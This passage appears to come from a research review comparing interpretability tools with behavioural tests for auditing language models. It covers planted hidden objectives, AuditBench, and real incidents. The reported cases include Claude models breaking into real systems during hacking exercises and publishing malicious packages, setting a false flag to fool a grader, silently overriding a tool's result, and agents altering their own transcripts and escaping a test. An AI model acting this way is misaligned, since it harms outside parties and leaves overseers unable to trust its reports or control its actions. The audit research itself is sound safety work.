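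The researchers could not check these figures against what the model "really" believed, so they looked at whether the figures changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions reflect something real, but the measure is crude. On a test involving blackmail, it showed less awareness than Claude had openly stated, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch it in a long response. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work as well, if it answers honestly.

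A developer can know that a model recognises tests without knowing how much better it behaves in them. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator used inspection tools, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of conversations reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An estimate like the change from 0 to 8 percent in Sonnet 4.5 would help.

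### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran a version of Olah's auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 errors all reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model therefore had dozens of odd habits, all because it did whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly.

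Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using a mixture of prompting, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The fourth team's failure doesn't show that inspection was necessary, because the team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, which included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder was just a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

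They reran the audit in 2026 to separate the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor, and they trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text without the invented documents. The auditor succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

With the natural language autoencoder, the auditor could do this without access to the training data. The auditor typically asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the response, and read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations across it. Some of these described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had no feature for the motive behind the habits and did not reliably help in any version of the audit.

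This is probably the best evidence that inspection can add something to testing, because prompting could reveal the habits but not easily their common cause. The natural language autoencoder helped the auditor explain the habits, though it did not significantly increase the number the auditor found.

However, the researchers had advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They knew from earlier work which layer had contained a feature for reward-model bias, and trained the autoencoder on that layer. When autoencoders were trained on a later layer, the descriptions of their features covered some of the habits but never mentioned reward models. The researchers also changed the scoring rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. This change is defensible, but it favours the tool they were testing.

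Simply searching the training text also worked well in one version. When the auditor could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately. The autoencoder gave no benefit and was nearly a distraction. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the first stage. They seemed to assume that a model's faults come from later training, and searched there.

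### AuditBench

One model with one hidden objective can't show how inspection compares with testing in general. In February 2026 Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

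Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations.

The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It uses text completion, in which the model continues raw text instead of answering a user, so the output may include information that the model has learned to leave out of its answers as an assistant. A second language model writes many different openings for the first to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. One makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplies the first words of the model's answer. All three are behavioural tests, but they need more access than a public chatbot usually offers.

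The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Their average effect compared with chat alone depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Planted by training on | Training against confession | Change with internal tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 |
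| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Averages can hide successes. One behaviour was scepticism about laws on AI. In a model trained on documents with the milder method, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features for regulation and criticism of government. With the text-completion tool it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so the autoencoder helped but wasn't necessary. None of the internal tools helped reveal another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Making the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

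### Why good evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could surface accurate evidence when tested on its own and still not help the investigator. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool. For example, when it had a text-completion tool but had to write the openings itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. Its success with text completion rose only after a second model wrote the openings.

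Other tools distracted the investigator. One form of steering was supposed to make the models more honest but often made them admit to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. A behavioural tool, a collection of summaries of test conversations, had the same effect. In runs where the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Its success rate was 30.9 percent.

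In other runs the investigator had the right evidence but did not see what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating.

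These failures might partly reflect the choice of investigator, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. A stronger model might notice the hint about programming, but it might also learn more from plain chat. The important comparison is between the best available investigator with the tool and the same investigator with only plain chat.

### Predicting natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in August 2026, with stronger models and behaviours that nobody had planted. They turned CHIVE's experiments into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often Gemma misstates the range by at least 30 points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the change was at most 15 points, and left out the rest. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to try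 each of those edits.

A second AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an inspection tool. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the agent rated a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
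|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

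The tools did influence the agents' estimates. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. An agent was assessing the claim that Gemma would change its answer if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that can write from those that can't, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate of the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

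In another case the autoencoder's descriptions misled the agent. A user had asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. When the researchers changed the default, the behaviour disappeared.

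Descriptions like these often mention both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connect the two. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, a judge model found only 3 for which the natural language autoencoder's output stated the connection. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, but they mostly repeated information the agent already had from the conversation. With the autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 also predicted no effect more often, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 percent and raised it on false ones from 74 to 81 percent.

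The test has limits, most of which Karvonen and colleagues point out. The agents could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt, because editing the prompt would have run the experiment they had to predict, and changing activations would have come close to it. So the result does not cover activation patching or steering. It also does not cover methods that trace circuits, which might show the connection between cause and behaviour that the activations alone did not. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

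The most important limit is that every behaviour in the test has a cause that editing the prompt can isolate. In those cases a developer doesn't need inspection, because running the edit gives the answer. Inspection would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for cases without a clean edit, and it is, but the evidence is indirect.

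The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. In the two small models tested for this, the ability apparently did not come from private information about their own workings, because another model learned to make the same predictions equally well from the same data.

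### How far planted failures resemble natural ones

The tools that did not help with natural behaviours have often helped auditors find planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planting a behaviour by narrow training leaves an anomaly in the activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look at which concepts are active when the model starts its answer and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers left no such anomaly, because its cause was the word "max", which appeared in the script along with everything else.

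Anders and colleagues had found something similar in image networks, where a method that spotted deliberate sabotage perfectly did barely better than guessing on natural-looking artefacts. Success also depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents and then trained not to confess by the milder method. It was 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations and then by the stronger method, although the planted behaviours were the same. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles a future model that hides a fault it developed by itself.

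Planted failures are still useful because they are the only cases in which researchers know for certain what an auditor should find. A tool that can't find them is unlikely to do better on more diffuse faults, so researchers can use them to rule tools out. In the hidden-objective audit, the auditor also had to connect many habits to one cause, not just spot an odd concept. But success on planted failures is weak evidence that a tool will find natural ones, and most of the good results for inspection in audits come from planted failures.

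### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lowered its expectations before most of these results appeared. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved how well they reconstruct activations, but could not say what better reconstruction was useful for. It learned more from trying them on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they generally did not. The autoencoders did similarly poorly at making a model forget particular information. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders also did no better than simple steering.

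The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person. A researcher who already knows what to look for is usually better off collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, which its leader explained in a talk (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team would choose measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting, and develop more elaborate tools only where those failed.

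Some researchers think this gives up too much. One reply to the announcement argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team accepts that this may be true and wants part of the field to continue the more ambitious work. It calls the hidden-objective audit a good test of whether researchers can understand a model, but warns that models built with planted failures for such experiments may have quirks that don't occur elsewhere.

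## Failures found in real systems

Finding a fault that nobody planted is better evidence that inspection works than finding a planted one, but there is no list of known faults to check the result against. The value of each case therefore depends on what first made someone suspicious, how much inspection added, whether anything else confirmed the result, and whether behavioural tests would have found the fault anyway.

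### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, dozens of research groups published neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often with high scores. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a network representative of these and then made slightly different versions of it. According to Physics World, they audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

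The models were accurate on held-out X-rays from the sources they had trained on and much less accurate on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers found this drop from the models' predictions alone, and it led them to look for shortcuts. Their heatmaps were often bright outside the lungs, on the left and right markers that hospital staff add, and around the shoulders and the edges of the picture, which show how the patient was positioned. When the researchers edited these parts, the predictions shifted, so the models were using them.

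The training data made such shortcuts easy to learn, because the COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative X-rays came from different collections. Suppose every positive X-ray comes from hospital A and every negative one from hospital B. A network that recognises only hospital A's marks will classify every held-out X-ray from these two hospitals correctly, but it can only guess at a third hospital with different marks.

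A test at another hospital exposes that network's shortcut, but not every shortcut. Suppose the third hospital X-rays 80 percent of its COVID-19 patients lying down, because they are very ill, and 30 percent of its other patients. With equal numbers of each, a network that labels everyone lying down "COVID-19" is right 75 percent of the time, and a developer might blame the remaining errors on unfamiliar equipment. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may work at the new hospital too, so a good score there doesn't prove that the model relies on signs of the disease.

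Contrast and sharpness depend on the X-ray machine and can also serve as shortcuts. Like other features of the whole image, they are hard to spot in a heatmap.

It is unclear whether the faulty models affected any patients. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

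### A network that read noise

A study from Case Western Reserve University describes a similar fault in materials science. Redad Mehdi and colleagues published it in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. Radar Digital summarises the results in *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*.

The task was to estimate how much of a titanium alloy is in each of two crystalline forms, alpha and beta, from the way the alloy scatters X-rays. Physicists know which part of the pattern contains the answer. X-rays scattered from evenly spaced layers of atoms reinforce each other only at angles $\theta$ that satisfy Bragg's law,

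$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers and $n$ is a whole number. With a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres and $n = 1$, layers 0.224 nanometres apart give a peak at 20.1 degrees, and layers 0.230 nanometres apart give one at 19.6 degrees. The two forms have different spacings and so produce different peaks, and the relative strength of the peaks indicates the proportions.

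Mehdi and colleagues compared two networks that had first trained on ordinary photographs, one of which had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. They then fine-tuned both on the same 250 real patterns. The networks did about equally well on conventional tests, but they differed in tests of robustness and in attention maps, which show the parts of the input a network emphasises. The network that had seen simulated patterns relied on the peaks, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise.

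The ordinary scores would not have raised suspicion, but a laboratory could probably have caught the fault without looking inside the model, by changing the background and leaving the peaks alone. The attention maps were also unusually easy to judge because the right rule was known in advance. But for the Alzheimer's test that relied on DNA fragment length, nobody had an equation to compare the model with.

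### Looking for the fault in the data

Both faults began in the training data, which developers can search before they train a model. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, describes a tool for this called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), built by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In G-AUDIT, an attribute of the data is risky if it helps predict the answer (utility) and a model could pick it up from the input (detectability).

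In a set of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic, a ruler predicts cancer because the cancer clinic often puts one beside a growth to track its size. The ruler is also easy to see, so a model could easily learn to rely on it. The patient's appointment number might also predict cancer if the cancer clinic numbers its patients differently, but there is little risk of a model relying on it if nothing in the photograph reveals the number.

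In one set of medical images, the riskiest attributes were the image's height, its width and the year of collection, none of which a doctor reviewing the images would be likely to suspect. In a set of health records for studying stigmatising language, the riskiest attribute was the clinical specialty, which for several tasks carried more risk than the patient's sex or race.

G-AUDIT examines data, so it can't show what a trained model uses. In the sentence pairs, for example, a data audit would have raised a false alarm about "always" and "never". An audit of recorded attributes would also miss a feature like the source tag on the horse photographs, which nobody had recorded because nobody had noticed it. But G-AUDIT takes little effort to run first, and it gives whoever later reads the heatmaps a list of things to look for.

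### Claude's replies in the wrong language

Language models train on far more text than anyone can audit this way. The best-documented naturally occurring faults in them come from Anthropic's audits of new Claude models before release. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The failure was noticeable without any tool, but its cause was unclear. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the user had mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have caused the switch. The autoencoder's descriptions already referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word with "champagne".

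They then examined five conversations that each ended in a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. These descriptions often contain invented details, but if the references to Russian had been invented, there should have been stray references to Korean and Spanish as well.

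The descriptions presented the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian, based on very slight cues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched and found data that matched.

The model's odd rule works on such data because a translated prompt still contains traces of the original language. A model that guesses the language from those traces and answers in it will have a lower loss than one that answers in English. The fault was therefore a shortcut in the ordinary sense, and more training on the same data would have strengthened it.

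This is probably the most convincing natural case for inspection, since the check was entirely separate from the tool. The matching defect in the data makes the explanation likely, though settling it would take a retrained model that no longer switched languages. Inspection may also have been unnecessary. Someone who saw the model answer in the wrong language might well have thought to use a program to search the training data for prompts and responses in different languages. When Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours of Claude to older models, those models often guessed the cause without any tool.

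### The sum that ignored the calculator

Opus 4.6 also sometimes disregarded the output of its own tools, which Anthropic first noticed through automated behavioural audits. In the example the researchers studied, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

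The model's answer of 491 is correct, but a user who asks for a tool's result usually wants that result. The same habit would do damage if the model's own answer were wrong.

The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but it relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and the descriptions leave out a good deal.

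An attribution graph, which traces the steps behind one output, supported the first part of the explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. Its answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The graph is a different method of inspection, with its own gaps. A behavioural check would be easy to add. If the model ignores the tool because it has already computed the answer, it should do so less often on problems too hard to solve without the tool, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers. A developer could vary the difficulty and plot how often the model reports the tool's result. The behavioural audit had already found the fault, and this check would test the explanation for it without inspecting the model's internals.

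### A false flag for the grader

In the third case, inspection found something the model's written output did not mention. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to complete a task without macros, which are short commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True".

Anyone who read the script closely could have seen that the variable is plainly false, but not why it was there. It could have been a careless leftover from an earlier version. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a program that would grade its work and treated the variable as a trick to mislead that program. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

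Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a toy version in Opus 4.6, the experiment with odd and even numbers. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions changed the model's answers, which shows that such descriptions can reflect something the model uses. The researchers did not check this reading on Mythos Preview, so the experiment doesn't establish that the descriptions did so in this script.

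A behavioural test could also investigate the motive. The researchers could give the model the same task many times, sometimes with a grader that obviously checks for such variables and sometimes with one that only runs the code. If the false variable appeared mostly with the first grader, that would be good evidence that the model meant it for the grader. But a developer first has to notice that the motive is worth investigating, and the descriptions did help with that here.

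### Attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models that were supposed to be doing hacking exercises broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of past runs, at first about 141,000 and later 481 million, rather than by inspecting which features the models used.

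In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public collection of software that Python programmers download. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation.

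In July 2026 Anthropic took this reasoning more or less at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgement, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. Most of the evidence that changed its view was behavioural:

| Test on Claude Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate copies judge each tool output on its own | 79 percent look like output from a real system |
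| The model's own reasoning during the incident | About 1 percent clearly treated as real |
| Rerun before the upload, with added signs that the target is real | Statements that it may be real rise from about 11 to 88 percent, harmful actions stay at about 45 percent |
| Rerun with a line stating outright that the host is live on the public internet | No uploads by the original route |
| Reminder of the permitted scope just before the next action | The model stops in 90 percent of reruns |
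| The same reminder three turns earlier | The model stops in 40 percent |

The first two rows suggest that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was partway through the task. The third shows that the model's stated view of the situation had little influence on what it did. Anthropic calls these two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The last two rows suggest that a few turns of the model's own activity are enough to override an instruction.

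Researchers also looked inside the model with natural language autoencoders and the template lens. The lens takes the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text and measures how closely a new activation resembles it. A high score for "fake", for example, means the activation looks like those that usually come before "fake". Because the autoencoders produce made-up details and the lens gives only scores for single words, the researchers took a result seriously when both tools pointed to the same concept.

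These tools "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. They also weakly suggested that a second model, an internal research system, had explained away evidence to continue its task. Anthropic trusts these results less than the written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting text.

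That order of trust is debatable. The written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July, and the answers to questions shifted with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers normally, but in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. Even so, nothing in the assessment depends on the inspection results. If they had been the opposite, the reruns would still show that the model went ahead when the evidence indicated that the target was real.

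The incidents also show where better inspection would be useful. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that reads activations might be less affected by such an argument, although such weak signals give little reason to expect that it would have raised an alarm. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, without inspecting the model's internals.

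Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. None of its tests gave the model an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope along with mixed signs of whether the environment was simulated or real, so none triggered the behaviour. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent.

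### The same model, questioned by someone else

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in another organisation's tests, which allows a rough comparison of methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the model was deliberately given internet access. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

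AISI ran its own investigation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, watched what the model did and asked it about the scope of its task. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Replication and questioning were enough to reach these results, which are close to Anthropic's conclusions about the PyPI incident. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

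In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigators' report mentions inspecting activations. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model again.

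Henry sees this as a missed opportunity to inspect the model's activations. The case for doing so is stronger when a system has tampered with its written record, because activations are harder to tamper with. But OpenAI says its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running, so turning it on would have done more to catch this incident than any new tool.

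### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

In December 2026 Lindsey gave incidents like these as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards research that could be applied to safety sooner. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation drove its decision. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for people who study activations.

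Another reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, a text-only monitor will cover less of it. The team therefore wants to develop monitors that read activations directly, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.

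Google DeepMind's team had made a comparable change a year earlier because it was disappointed by what its tools could do on practical tasks. Lindsey, by contrast, argues mostly that inspection is needed more, but that doesn't make the tools any better. The weak results from the PyPI incident came from the kind of investigation that the team now wants to support.

Anthropic has added tests that target the behaviours seen in its incidents, but still finds it hard to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably before release. A method that has explained several known faults may be of little use for ruling out unknown ones, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to release a system.

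### Who reports the cases

Published cases can't show how often inspection works, because researchers rarely write up the times it fails. If a team tries a tool on 50 strange behaviours and it helps with three, a paper about those three would look the same as if the tool had helped every time.

The people who report successes tend to be those who made the tools. The three Claude cases described before the incidents come from the paper that introduced natural language autoencoders. Su-In Lee, the senior author of the COVID-19 study, earlier co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP. This is no reason to disbelieve them, and toolmakers are usually the first to have the skill and access to use the tools. Anthropic's incident assessment is more informative about the tools in one respect, because its purpose was to explain an incident and it reported that inspection had contributed little.

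The table leaves out G-AUDIT, which examines data and not a trained system.

| Fault | What first raised suspicion | What inspection showed | Separate check | Would behavioural tests have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 detectors used marks and positioning | Lower accuracy on X-rays from elsewhere | Heatmaps bright outside the lungs | Edits to the X-rays changed the predictions | To find the fault, yes; to find its cause, only with a good guess about what to edit |
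| Diffraction network used noise | Nothing in the ordinary scores | Emphasis on background texture instead of the peaks | Tests of robustness | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language | The replies themselves | A persistent assumption about the user's first language | Matching defect in the training data | To find the fault, yes; a search of the data could have found the cause |
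| Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result | Automated behavioural audit | The model had computed its answer beforehand | An attribution graph, which is also inspection | To find the fault, yes; varying the difficulty could test the cause |
| Claude Mythos Preview set a false variable | Autoencoder descriptions during an audit | Unwritten reasoning about misleading a grader | None on this model, a toy test on another | To find the false variable, yes; the motive would need a well-chosen experiment |
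| Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems | A search of past runs | Weak signs that its statements did not match its internal state | Reruns with edited evidence | Yes, for all the main conclusions |
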